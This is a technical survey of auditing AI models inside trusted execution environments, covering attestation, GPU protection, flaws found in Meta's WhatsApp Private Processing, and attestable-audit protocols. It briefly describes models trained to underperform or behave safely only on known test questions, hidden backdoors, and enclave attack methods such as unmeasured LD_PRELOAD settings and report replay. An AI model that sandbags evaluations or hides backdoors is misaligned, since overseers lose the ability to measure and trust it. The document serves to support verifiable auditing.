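# Auditing confidential AI models inside trusted execution environments: attestation, overhead and limits at frontier scale

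## Why auditors and developers need a shared machine neither can look into

A trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, is a part of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts, so that even the people who run the machine should not be able to read or alter what is inside. The hardware can also sign a report of the software it has loaded, which a remote user can check before sending any data. Groups of hospitals or banks can use enclaves to analyze their pooled records without showing them to one another. AI auditing poses a similar problem, because producing a score requires running an outside auditor's secret test questions on a developer's secret model.

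Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a company's unreleased model could help someone grow a dangerous virus, and appoints an auditor who has a few hundred difficult laboratory questions. Tests like this do happen. OpenAI gave outside testers secure access to early checkpoints of GPT-5 (versions saved before release), and the assessments included SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. But even when both sides are willing, one usually has to show the other something it would rather keep private.

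### What the developer is protecting

A language model is mostly a very large file of numbers called weights, or parameters. To train the model, the developer runs a vast amount of text, the training data, through it, and an algorithm adjusts the weights until the model predicts that text well. Later training teaches it to follow instructions and refuse some requests. Inference is the use of the finished model. The weights stay fixed, and a computer combines them with a prompt to calculate an answer. Inference requires the weights and a comparatively small amount of code, so anyone who copies the file gets most of what the developer paid for and can retrain the model to stop refusing requests.

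In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) say developers withhold model weights because of the size of the investment, the intellectual property and the possible dangerous uses. They know of no outside evaluator who has received an unencrypted copy of a frontier model's weights to keep a benchmark private. Developers treat training data much the same way. A detailed breakdown would help an auditor work out what the model may have learned, but in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn that it could also show competitors how the developer selects its data and trains for safety.

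In the virology case, a leak would be worse than a business loss. If the model is as capable as the regulator fears, a stolen copy is the harm the regulator ordered the test to prevent.

### What the auditor is protecting

A test is informative only if the model has not been trained on it. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models, of up to 344 million parameters, on text mixed with varying numbers of copies of the test questions from MATH, a mathematics benchmark. Scores rose with the number of copies and the size of the model, and the gains came from memorization. Even a single copy lowered the models' prediction error below the minimum that the researchers estimated was possible with clean training text.

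Those models are tiny by current standards, but leakage also occurs outside laboratory experiments. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) covers 20 benchmarks and reports that some base models (those not yet trained to follow instructions) reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. Giving those items zero credit lowered some models' scores substantially and changed their ranking.

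Outsiders usually test a model through an API, the online interface through which customers send it prompts, so their questions arrive on the developer's servers as plain text even if nobody cheats. A contract can forbid the developer to store them. Trask and colleagues accept that contracts and no-logging rules have long kept test prompts confidential, but they object that the auditor has to take this on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies often decline to guarantee that they will not train on evaluation data.

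Developers could also game the test deliberately. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for verification devices attached to AI chips, points out that a developer who knew the questions could train a model to underperform on those tasks, or to behave safely only there. This matters a good deal for the virology test, because accidental contamination tends to raise the score, while a company that wants permission to release its model would want a low one. Once the questions are known, the regulator cannot tell whether the score is too high or too low. The material may also be dangerous. Charnock and colleagues note that detailed evaluation transcripts can contain hazardous information about specific pathogens, which is a reason to keep few copies.

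An auditor that reveals its questions to a provider through an API also can't be sure which model answered them. According to Brundage and colleagues, providers under heavy load sometimes swap in a weaker model, or a quantized one (compressed by storing its weights less precisely), without telling anyone, and outsiders have little ability to notice.

### How deep an audit has to reach

Brundage and colleagues sort the access that an auditor might need into four kinds. The example questions below apply them to the virology case.

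| Access | What the auditor can use | A question it can help answer |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Prompts and the model's answers | Does the model answer the laboratory questions correctly when asked? |
| Grey-box | The above, plus some internals, such as the probabilities of possible next words | When the model gives a wrong answer, does it still rate the right one as likely? |
| White-box | The above, plus the weights, the architecture and all activations (the values calculated on the way to an answer) | Did safety training remove the knowledge, or can a small change to the weights bring it back? |
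| Outside-the-box | Training data, source code, logs, internal documents | Did the developer really filter virology papers out of the training data? |

The first three kinds are cumulative, and the last is separate from them. The labels are not used consistently. Brundage and colleagues count a view of the model's written-out reasoning as grey-box access, whereas Charnock and colleagues allow it under black-box. The two papers also classify fine-tuning (further training on data of the auditor's choosing) differently. An audit contract would do better to list the actual interfaces than to rely on the labels.

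Auditors need more than the black-box access in the first row because a refusal, a deliberate wrong answer and plain ignorance can look the same from outside. Charnock and colleagues add that prompting can't efficiently cover the space of possible inputs, and that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behavior). Fine-tuning and access to activations can bring out abilities that prompting misses.

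The same access also leaks information about the model. Probabilities alone can be enough to work out a model's internal dimensions, and activations and gradients (the signals that training uses to adjust weights) make it easier to reconstruct parts of the model, potentially the weights themselves. The most informative audits therefore also expose the most of the model. Developers can limit the damage with restricted interfaces or by having the auditor work on their premises, as Charnock and colleagues suggest, but both run the auditor's questions on the developer's machines.

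### What outsiders get in 2026

At the start of the year, Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators had only black-box API access and rarely if ever saw training data or model internals. Time was also short. Charnock and colleagues write that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but the external evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about one week.

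*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that by September evaluators still usually tested model checkpoints through an API. A few, however, had begun working inside the companies. In March the evaluation group METR placed one person at Anthropic for three weeks to attack part of the company's system for monitoring internal AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about. In July and August METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating a security incident, though they could not query the model involved.

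In November OpenAI extended the idea to four organizations, listed in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access". OpenAI's chief executive had promised "employee-like access", and critics thought the arrangement fell well short of that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages. An enclave would do little to address that complaint, because it protects files and computations, and much of what an embedded assessor learns comes from talking to staff.

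Developers also still decide whether to give access. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites reports that Britain's AI Security Institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. Demand for audits is growing, but hiring an auditor does not settle what the auditor may access. Illinois now requires large frontier developers to retain an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with its AI safety law. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that these pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

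### What an enclave adds

Ordinary encryption protects a file on a disk or on its way across a network. But a processor has to decrypt the file to compute with it, and an administrator of the machine can normally read it from memory at that point. An enclave prevents this. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains that the chip encrypts data before writing it to memory and decrypts it only when a computation needs it. According to Trask and colleagues, the chip makes a new key each time an enclave starts and destroys it when the enclave stops, and no software can read the key, including the cloud provider's. Someone who physically examined the memory would find scrambled data. The hardware also keeps the operator's software out of the enclave while it runs.

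Secrecy alone would not be enough, because a dishonest operator could run a different program and send back an invented result. To guard against this, the chip signs a report listing hashes of the software, which are short fingerprints that change if the software changes. It signs with a key derived from secret numbers that the manufacturer builds into each chip. Checking such a report from a distance is called remote attestation.

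Trask and colleagues conclude that the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer would have to collude to defeat the protection. This somewhat overstates the protection, since researchers have repeatedly attacked enclaves through hardware flaws without any collusion. Still, the auditor in the virology case would be relying on the security of a chip instead of the developer's good behavior.

Chip makers designed enclaves to protect one customer from one cloud provider, but an audit has two customers who do not trust each other. Trask and colleagues show how an enclave can serve both, using an old puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. One of them starts an enclave with a small public program that takes two numbers, outputs which is larger, deletes everything and shuts down. They send in their numbers only after both have checked the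 signed report. The program matters as much as the hardware, because an enclave would also hide the activity of software that copied the balances to a third party.

A double-blind evaluation uses model weights and test questions in place of the balances, hiding the weights from the auditor and the questions from the developer. Trask and colleagues carried one out on a Gemini model in 2026. For the virology test, the company would send its encrypted weights to the enclave, and the auditor would send its questions. Inside the enclave, the model would answer the questions and a program would grade the answers. Only the score would leave.

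### From small enclaves to GPUs

The first widely available version, Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), could not have done this. It arrived in PC processors in 2015 and protected a single application or part of one. Programmers had to separate the sensitive code from the rest, and early chips reserved only about a hundred megabytes of memory for enclaves. That is plenty for a password or a signing key, but a model with one billion weights, at two bytes each, needs two gigabytes.

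Chip makers then extended the protected area to cover a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. A cloud provider can run many of these on one server. AMD's SEV-SNP (2021) and Intel's TDX (2023) encrypt the entire virtual machine, which is then called a confidential virtual machine. Ordinary AI software runs in it with few changes. However, more software must be trusted, because the operating system and all its supporting software are now inside the protected area, and a flaw in any of them can expose the secrets.

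Large models also need graphics processors (GPUs), which aren't covered by protection limited to the main processor. Nvidia extended the protection to the GPU with a confidential-computing mode, introduced with its H100 family in 2022. Commercial services have since adopted the approach. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) cites a Microsoft Azure service that runs a language model inside a TDX virtual machine and publishes which versions of the model and its software it has approved. The service is designed to keep the weights from the cloud operator and the users' prompts from the model's owner, and an audit needs nearly the same protections.

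### Who is involved, and what each wants

Besides the developer and the auditor, an enclave audit involves the host that operates the machine, the chip maker whose keys authenticate the signed report, and often a regulator or someone else who will act on the result.

| Party | Wants to hide | Wants proved |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weights, architecture, inference code, training data | That nothing except the agreed result leaves the enclave |
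| Auditor | Questions, reference answers, sometimes the grading method | That the right model answered, and that the questions went nowhere else |
| Host | Its other customers' data and the details of its own systems | That it could not have read either side's files |
| Chip maker | The secret keys and the closed code in its chips | That a signed report comes from a genuine chip with current firmware |
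| Regulator | Possibly the score at which it would intervene | That the agreed test ran in full and nobody altered the result |

One organization can fill two of these roles. Trask and colleagues let either the developer or the auditor rent and start the enclave, which gives that party no privilege except the power to switch it off. The overlap matters more if the developer owns the data center, because the auditor then relies on the chip to keep out the party with the most reason to look inside.

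The regulator may never touch the machine, so it needs a lasting record of which model ran, on which questions, and how many times. The number of runs matters because a developer can choose which results to publish. Trask and colleagues note that one frontier lab tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, and then published the one that scored best.

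## How an enclave proves what it is running

The auditor in the virology case may never see the machine that will hold its questions. It has only a network connection, and ordinary replies don't show whether they come from a real enclave. The developer is in the same position if a cloud company runs the hardware. Remote attestation lets each of them check what is at the other end of the connection before sending anything secret.

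*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues) defines the usual terms. The attester is the machine that produces evidence about itself. The verifier checks that evidence, partly by comparing it with reference values, the measurements expected if the right software has loaded. A reference-value provider, typically the software's maker, supplies those values, and the chip maker vouches for the hardware. In a double-blind evaluation, the enclave is the attester, and the developer and the auditor should each act as a verifier, since neither wants to rely on the other's verification.

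Meta's Private Processing service for WhatsApp is a good example because both its design and its early mistakes are public. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that Meta cannot read them, but some users want an AI model to summarize their chats. Private Processing therefore runs the model in AMD confidential virtual machines with Nvidia GPUs attached. Meta describes the design in *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025, last updated October 2026). Before launch, Meta hired the security firm Trail of Bits to look for weaknesses, and six consultants spent 12 engineer-weeks on the review. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) lists the 28 problems they found, eight of them of high severity.

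### From the chip's key to the release of the weights

An AMD chip derives a signing key from the secret that AMD built into it and the version numbers of its firmware (the low-level software that runs the chip). AMD issues a certificate for the matching public key, and a chain of certificates connects it to a root key that AMD controls. To forge a report, a host would need a signing key with such a certificate, which it would have to extract from a real chip. Attackers with physical access have sometimes done this.

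When the virtual machine starts, a separate security processor on the chip hashes the starting software before any of it runs. In Meta's system, this first measurement covers the virtual machine's firmware, the Linux kernel, the kernel's startup settings and a small initial file system, which holds the expected hash of the main file system and checks it before handing over control. A program in the main file system then checks the application packages. The order matters because a tampered kernel, once running, could report the hash of a clean one. If the host replaces a later layer, the layer before it detects the mismatch, unless the host replaces that layer too, which changes the first measurement.

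A valid report shows that a genuine enclave exists somewhere, but the auditor may not be connected to it. A dishonest host could start a real enclave, collect its report and pass it to the auditor while answering from an ordinary computer. To prevent this, software inside the enclave generates a fresh key pair, keeps the private key in encrypted memory and puts a hash of the public key in the report. The auditor uses that public key to set up an encrypted connection, which a computer without the private key cannot complete.

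The verifier also sends a nonce, a random number that it uses only once, which the report has to include. In Meta's system the chip's signature then covers all of the following:

- the measurements of the software,
- the firmware versions and security settings,
- the hash of the new public key,
- the hash of a bundle of further evidence, which contains the nonce.

The nonce prevents replay, the reuse of an old report on a new connection. Hess and colleagues found that WhatsApp's original design had no nonce, so one report worked for any number of connections. In their attack scenario, engineers at Meta buy an AMD processor, boot the genuine WhatsApp software on it and extract the enclave's private key by a physical attack, taking as long as they need. They then carry the key and the report into Meta's network and put an ordinary computer between the users and the real service. Every phone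 that connects accepts the old report, and the engineers read the messages. Meta now includes each connection's nonce in the report, so a report copied from one connection fails on any other.

After receiving the report, the verifier follows the certificates up to the chip maker's root key. It needs its own trusted copy of that key. WhatsApp's app, for example, has AMD's built in. The verifier also confirms that the nonce and the public key match the connection, that debugging is off, and that the firmware is recent enough to include the necessary security fixes.

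The firmware check should rely on the version in AMD's certificate, because compromised firmware can write any version number into the report but cannot derive the signing key of a newer version. WhatsApp's app originally read the number in the report, so an attacker could have passed off an old chip with a known flaw as fully patched. Meta's software now checks that the two versions match.

Finally, the verifier compares the software measurements with its reference values, and nothing secret is sent unless they match. The encrypted weights may already be on the machine by then, since they are useless without the key. In Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, a program inside the enclave asks an outside key server for the decryption key and sends its evidence. The server passes the evidence to a checking service, which returns a token if everything matches.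 The program exchanges the token for the key, which arrives in protected memory, and decrypts the model there.

Whoever runs the key server has a lot of power. Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* lists a compromised key-release administrator among the dangers the design does not cover, because that person could approve a program that copies the weights out. In an audit, the developer would want to control the key server for the weights, and the auditor would want to control a separate one for the questions.

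### Adding the GPU

A large model does most of its calculations on GPUs, which the processor's report does not cover. Nvidia keeps much of its protection system secret, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues had to reconstruct it for *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025). They modified the open parts of the driver for an H100, intercepted its messages to the GPU and compared what they saw with Nvidia's patents.

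Nvidia fuses a unique identity key into each GPU. The GPU has its own startup sequence, in which several small control processors start in a fixed order and run only firmware that Nvidia has signed. The GPU also derives the key that will sign its reports by combining its fused secret with hashes of particular firmware.

The driver inside the confidential virtual machine next agrees on a shared secret with the GPU using SPDM, a standard protocol for authenticating devices. From this secret the two sides derive 44 keys for different directions and kinds of traffic. Everything they exchange passes through memory that the host can read, so the sender encrypts data before placing it there, and the receiver decrypts it on the protected side. Counters advance with every message, so the receiver rejects an old message if the host sends it again.

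A firewall also blocks the host from the GPU's protected memory and from most of its control registers, the storage locations software uses to configure a device. Gu and colleagues tested this by reading the whole 16-megabyte register space, four bytes at a time. With confidential-computing mode on, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, but 1,042 locations still returned values, and Nvidia has not documented what most registers do. They also found that part of the command traffic is unencrypted. The contents of each command are safe, but a host can see when the driver issues one and may be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands. This doesn't leak weights directly, but the protection is weaker than the full integrity one might expect.

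To check the GPU, software in the virtual machine collects a chain of five certificates leading to Nvidia's root. It substitutes its own copy of the root certificate, in case a compromised driver has supplied a false one, and checks with an Nvidia service whether any of the certificates is no longer valid. It then requests the GPU's signed report, which contains 64 measurement records, and compares these with the expected values Nvidia publishes for each driver and firmware version. If everything matches, the user can switch the GPU to its ready state.

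The auditor must now treat evidence from two manufacturers as a description of one system. In Meta's design, the virtual machine checks the GPU during its own boot and shuts down if the check fails. The code for this check is part of the measured software, so a phone that accepts the processor's report also indirectly accepts the GPU. Birkholz and colleagues call such a system a composite device, and the component that attests for the rest its lead attester. Nvidia's key-release design instead sends both reports to the outside checking service, which forwards the GPU's report to a service run by Nvidia. Meta's approach is simpler for the remote party, but an auditor would have to read the boot code to know how strict the GPU check is.

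The Meta virtual machines that Trail of Bits first examined switched on the GPU's confidential-computing mode but did not request its attestation report. A malicious host could therefore have defeated the earlier protections by attaching a device that impersonated a protected Nvidia GPU, recorded all the data and passed the work to a real GPU with its protection off. Meta fixed this, and the boot check now also covers the switches that connect the GPUs.

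### Why a hash means little by itself

If every check succeeds, the auditor knows that the enclave has loaded software with a certain hash, which *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) describes as knowing that "something with this digest is running". The hash does not show whether that software deletes the test questions afterward or sends them to the developer.

If the source code is public, the auditor can read it, compile it and calculate the hash itself. This works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always produces the same file. Ordinary builds often aren't, because compilers may insert the time or a folder name. In the design of Trask and colleagues, every layer above the chip's own firmware is built reproducibly from public source. The auditor can also let someone it trusts do the rebuilding. Since all honest rebuilds agree, one person can expose a substituted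 program by publishing a mismatch. The chip's firmware remains closed, so users have to trust its maker. But everyone's hardware runs the same firmware, so an operator would find it hard to use the firmware to target one auditor.

When Trail of Bits reviewed the WhatsApp software, nobody outside Meta could rebuild it from source, and a single developer inside the company could have changed a component without anyone else noticing. For example, the program that starts the kernel compares 32-byte hashes of the files it loads with expected values. Hess and colleagues explain that a dishonest developer could replace it with a version that compares only the first four bytes but behaves normally in every ordinary test. Four bytes have only about 4.3 billion possible values, so the developer could generate altered startup files until one matched. Meta has since automated its builds and now records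 where each component comes from. Trail of Bits still rated the problem as partly resolved in August 2025 because outsiders could not fully reproduce the software.

Meta relies more on a transparency log, a public list that can be added to but should never lose entries. It submits the hash of each release to a log kept by the internet company Cloudflare, which signs the entry. WhatsApp's app connects to an enclave only if it has a valid signature. Meta has also committed to releasing the logged programs to researchers. The log makes it hard to run a special version for one victim without leaving a trace that someone might later investigate, though an entry is not evidence that a program is harmless.

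The details of a log matter as much as those of a report. WhatsApp's app originally accepted entries from any of Meta's logs, including test logs that nobody monitored, and entries never expired. An engineer could have brought back a version with a known flaw. The app now accepts only certain logs, and entries for the virtual machine's software expire after three weeks. Meta also publishes a list of withdrawn releases every three hours.

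Cloudflare signs the state of the log at regular intervals but doesn't link each signed state to the previous one, so Cloudflare and Meta could still collude to show different histories to different people. Hess and colleagues recommend including the previous state's hash in each new one, so that two people who agree on the latest state agree on the whole history. In October 2026, Meta still described the log as a simple list kept by a third party, without the tree of linked hashes that many public logs use.

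### Settings and files that nobody measured

Software can be public, reproducible and correctly hashed and still behave unexpectedly because of an input the hash doesn't cover. Trail of Bits found two serious cases of this in the WhatsApp system.

After the chip had taken its measurement, the virtual machine read a disk image supplied by the host. One file on it contained environment variables, which are named settings that the operating system passes to programs. On Linux, a variable called LD_PRELOAD makes a program load extra code before it starts. A malicious employee could have set this variable and put the extra code on the same disk, disguised as an ordinary data file. That code would then have run with full privileges inside the enclave without changing the signed report. Meta now accepts only a fixed set of variables, with values of at most 50 harmless characters.

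The other case involved ACPI tables, which describe a computer's hardware to its operating system and can contain small programs. The host supplies these tables to a virtual machine at startup, and WhatsApp's measurement did not include them. The consultants created a table for a nonexistent device and used it to write a value of their choice into the virtual machine's memory. An attacker could have used the same method to read messages or keys. The measured startup software now contains the expected hash of the tables and checks them against it.

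A hash can also cover a file's contents and miss how the system uses it. Meta's model weights and prompts are private, so it publishes only their hashes. To hash a folder, its software hashed each file, put the results in order of file name and hashed the list, but left out the names themselves. For a folder with files *a* and *b*, the result was

H( H(contents of *a*) ‖ H(contents of *b*) )

where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two strings. The result stays the same if someone renames the files without changing their order. An engineer could therefore add a file that the system ignores, wait for reviewers to pass over it, and later rename it so that the system loads it as the model.

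Meta left this problem unresolved. It argued that the private files cannot contain programs that run inside the enclave, and that internal reviews make the attack difficult. Accepting that risk may be reasonable for a service that summarizes messages, but it would not be for an audit, because a different weights file, prompt or even minor setting can change a test score without running any outside code. For example, if an unmeasured file limited the virology model's answers to ten words, its score would fall but every signature would still be valid.

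The obvious remedy is to measure everything that can affect the result, including files that load after startup. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture, which Imamura describes, hashes files as the system opens them and records the hashes in a log. It adds each entry to a running hash in a protected register, which software can extend but not rewrite. The verifier recalculates the running hash from the log, and if someone has removed or altered an entry, the result won't match the register.

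A failed check also has to stop the system. WhatsApp's virtual machine compared its private files with the log, but when Trail of Bits altered a file, it printed an error and started the service anyway. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) recommends negative tests, in which engineers deliberately corrupt an input and confirm that the system refuses it. The firm believes such tests would have caught many of the problems it found.

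By the end of the review, Meta had resolved 16 of the 28 problems, partly resolved four and left eight unresolved, all of low or informational severity. It only partly resolved two of the eight high-severity problems: the lack of reproducible builds and the app's acceptance of AMD processors that did not belong to Meta. Trail of Bits attributes the findings to gaps in implementation and does not consider enclaves fundamentally flawed. That seems fair, but it is not entirely reassuring for an auditor, because the attestation reports would still have been valid despite several of these problems, and finding them took specialists with full access to the source code.

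### When the developer's software is secret

A developer may refuse to give an auditor full access to the code that runs its model, because that code can contain trade secrets. The auditor then can't calculate the reference value and has to ask the developer for it. Checking the developer's software against a value the developer supplied protects the auditor against a dishonest host but not against a dishonest developer.

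Companies mostly handle this by contract. According to Nvidia, the parties can agree on signed files, measured builds, permitted network connections and logging rules without reading all of each other's code, although sensitive deployments may still need a source review or an outside audit. Imamura proposes a technical alternative in which enclaves inspect the code and keep it secret.

The method uses two additional enclaves before the evaluation. One compiles the developer's source code, a step called attestable build, which Imamura takes from earlier work by Hugenroth and colleagues. The other runs automatic checks on the same source code, a new step called attestable audit. These checks could include fuzzing (feeding a program large numbers of unusual inputs to see what breaks), a review by an AI model or the checking of a mathematical proof. For the virology test, the most useful check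 might be searching for any way the questions could leave the enclave. The build and audit programs must be open to inspection so that the verifier can calculate their reference values without the developer's help.

Let *S* be the source code, *C* the build settings and *B* the finished program, with measurement m(*B*). Let *A* be the public settings of the audit, *X* any private supporting material, such as a proof, and *V* the verdict. The enclaves then produce three pieces of evidence:

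| Where it comes from | What the signed report commits to |
|---|---|
| Build enclave | H(*S*), H(*C*), m(*B*) |
| Audit enclave | H(*S*), H(*C*), H(*X*), *A*, *V* |
| Enclave running the developer's program | its own measurement, *m* |

The verifier checks the three signatures and the measurements of the build and audit programs. It then confirms that *m* = m(*B*), and that H(*S*) and H(*C*) are the same in both certificates. This gives a chain:

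*m* = m(*B*) → H(*S*), H(*C*) → *V*

The running program came from source code *S* with settings *C*, and the audit of the same code and settings produced verdict *V*. If a developer has clean code audited but runs something else, the test *m* = m(*B*) fails. Combining certificates from different programs fails the comparison of H(*S*). The verifier sees neither the source code nor the finished program, although someone could discover the contents of a very short or predictable file by hashing guesses until one matches.

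The most serious weakness is that the developer chooses which certificates to show. It can run many audits, perhaps with different tools or settings, and present only the favorable ones. A certificate therefore shows the result of one audit, but not whether others failed. Imamura proposes that the verifier specify in advance which audits it requires. This should work well for a regulator that can write the requirement into its rules, but less well for an outside auditor who depends on the developer's cooperation.

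The verdict is also only as reliable as the tool that produced it. A proof checker can establish that a property holds under stated assumptions, while fuzzing shows only that one run found no failures. If the compiler in the build enclave contained a backdoor, the whole chain would still pass verification. The certificates also do not cover libraries that the program loads from its environment at runtime, so the running enclave has to measure those separately.

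Unlike an ordinary attestation report, these certificates need no nonce because they record a finished computation. The developer can reuse them each time it runs the same program. If the chip maker withdraws its approval of the firmware that was running at the time, the certificates lose their value and the developer has to repeat the build and the audit. Without a reproducible build, the new program may have a different hash, and the developer would then have to replace the program in use. Imamura also recommends that a neutral company host the two enclaves, because a developer with physical access to the machine might be able to extract its signing key.

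The method is still mostly theoretical. Imamura's prototype puts a Python script into an Intel SGX enclave, checks its syntax, scans it with Bandit, a standard security tool, and signs the result together with the script's hash. This demonstrates how to create an audit certificate but not the full chain of checks, and scanning a script is far easier than auditing the code that serves a frontier model. Imamura suggests extending the method to model weights by treating the weights file as *S*, leaving out the build enclave and using a benchmark score as the verdict.

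## Running an agreed test on sealed weights

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, had already designed the kind of test Imamura suggests for model weights and built a small working version. They were responding to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024), which lists verifiable audits among the field's unsolved technical problems. Their protocol is for cases where the developer won't share its weights and the auditor will show its test only to a regulator. Neither needs to own the machine that runs the audit. One enclave prepares the model, another runs the audit, and a third serves the audited model to users.

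### From encrypted weights to a signed score

The auditor and the regulator first agree on the test code and the questions. Each stage then begins with the usual attestation, in which a fresh enclave running public software publishes a signed report that includes its new public key. Anyone delivering a file checks this report, encrypts the file with a new secret key, and encrypts that key so that only the enclave can recover it.

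The preparation stage is optional. Some enclaves are too small for the original model, so the developer may need a quantized copy. The developer sends the encrypted original to the preparation enclave, which decrypts it, quantizes it and hashes both versions. The chip signs the two hashes, and the enclave publishes the resulting certificate in a transparency log. The enclave then returns the encrypted quantized copy to the developer and shuts down. Outsiders can check that a known program made the quantized copy from the original without seeing either file.

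The audit enclave receives encrypted files from both sides: the model from the developer, and the code and questions from the auditor. It runs the test in a sandbox, an isolated compartment that prevents either party's code from interfering with the enclave's own software. The test code produces a single aggregated result, such as the percentage of correct answers. The enclave publishes this result with a signed certificate and shuts down. In simplified form, the certificate is

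σ = Sign( *m* ‖ H(*M*) ‖ H(*T*) ‖ H(*D*) ‖ H(*R*) )

where *m* is the measurement of the enclave's software, *M* the model that it tested, *T* the test code, *D* the dataset and *R* the result. As before, H is the hash function and ‖ means joining. If anyone changes the model, the questions or the score, the signature no longer matches.

The signature has to cover the test result. Schnabl and colleagues write that it does, but in their pseudocode the chip signs only the hashes of the model and the test, and the enclave publishes the score separately. If a programmer followed the pseudocode literally, the certificate would stay valid whatever score was published with it.

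The serving enclave downloads the earlier certificates and includes them in its own signed report, so users can see the audit result before they send a prompt. The developer uploads the encrypted weights, and the enclave hashes them and shuts down if the hash differs from the one in the certificates. A user then sends an encrypted prompt and gets an encrypted answer, along with a signature over the model's hash, the prompt, the answer and the audit result. If the answer is dangerous, the user can show the signed exchange to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

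### What a reader of the certificate still has to know

Someone who sees only the certificate can't tell whether H(*D*) belongs to a demanding virology test or to ten easy questions. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, which builds on this protocol, proposes that the responsible agency sign a public list of approved hashes for the model, the scoring rules, the prompt template and the software, and enter it in a transparency log before any evaluation. The agency then can't quietly change the rules afterward. The paper also warns of a conflict of interest if the agency that runs the evaluation maintains the list, and prefers an independent custodian. In the virology case, the regulator could fill that role.

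The list would not stop a developer from repeating the test until it liked the score. A language model's output is usually partly random, so the same model can score differently each time. The protocol publishes every finished audit, which helps, but a host can cut the enclave's connection before the enclave publishes the result. Schnabl and colleagues explicitly leave such denial-of-service attacks out of their threat model. One remedy would be to log the enclave's first report, before the model and the questions arrive. An interrupted run would then leave an entry with no result, and the regulator could ask why.

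### The 2025 prototype

The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with eight billion parameters, quantized to 4 bits per weight. The prototype used Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's technology for setting aside part of a cloud server's processor and memory. Amazon therefore both hosted the prototype and supplied the hardware that everyone had to trust. Schnabl and colleagues sent the model 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), XSum (summaries of news articles) and ToxicChat (user messages, some of which try to provoke toxic replies). They repeated the tests on two ordinary processor setups and on an L40S, an Nvidia data-center GPU.

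| | Enclave, 4 cores | Ordinary processor, 4 cores | Ordinary processor, 8 cores | L40S GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision of the weights | 4-bit | 4-bit | 4-bit | 16-bit |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity of summaries to the reference | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
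| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

The prototype produced 1.84 tokens (words or parts of words) per second. At that speed, a 1,000-token answer takes about nine minutes, so the prototype suited only small tests with short answers.

The paper's headline figure, that the benchmarks cost 21.7 times as much in the enclave as on a GPU, is too low. The enclave cost $5.80 and the GPU $0.12, a ratio of about 48. The figure of 21.7 matches an ordinary four-core processor, which cost $2.61. The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as that processor, mainly because it needed a larger server to get the same four cores.

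The enclave itself caused very little of the slowdown, reducing throughput by about 10% compared with an ordinary processor with the same number of cores. The rest came from running a language model without a GPU, a limitation that GPUs with a confidential-computing mode have since removed. Schnabl and colleagues expected a GPU version to cost as little as five times as much as ordinary inference, and even this has turned out to be pessimistic. The prototype's speed and cost are now out of date, but the protocol doesn't depend on Nitro and should work on newer hardware.

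The enclave does not appear to have distorted the test. All three processor setups used the same quantized model, and their MMLU scores differ by only four points, about what chance would produce with 500 questions. The GPU score differs more because the GPU ran a different version of the model with a different input length limit.

### A signature in place of a proof

The certificate does a similar job to a mathematical proof that the test ran as agreed. *Confidential Computing Proofs*, by Russinovich, Fournet and colleagues, develops this comparison, starting from a statement with public and private parts, for example that a secret database has a certain hash and that a certain query on it returns a certain answer. A good proof convinces an outsider that the statement is true (soundness) and reveals nothing else about the database (zero knowledge). In an audit, the statement is that running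 this test on this model gives this score. The hashes and the score are public, while the weights and the questions are private.

Cryptographers have known since the 1980s how to prove, without special hardware, that a calculation was done correctly. Modern systems turn each step of the calculation into equations. The prover commits to all the intermediate values, and the verifier checks the equations at random points, where a false calculation would almost certainly fail. An enclave's certificate is instead a signature that a properly working chip would produce only after running the program, and it contains no trace of the calculation.

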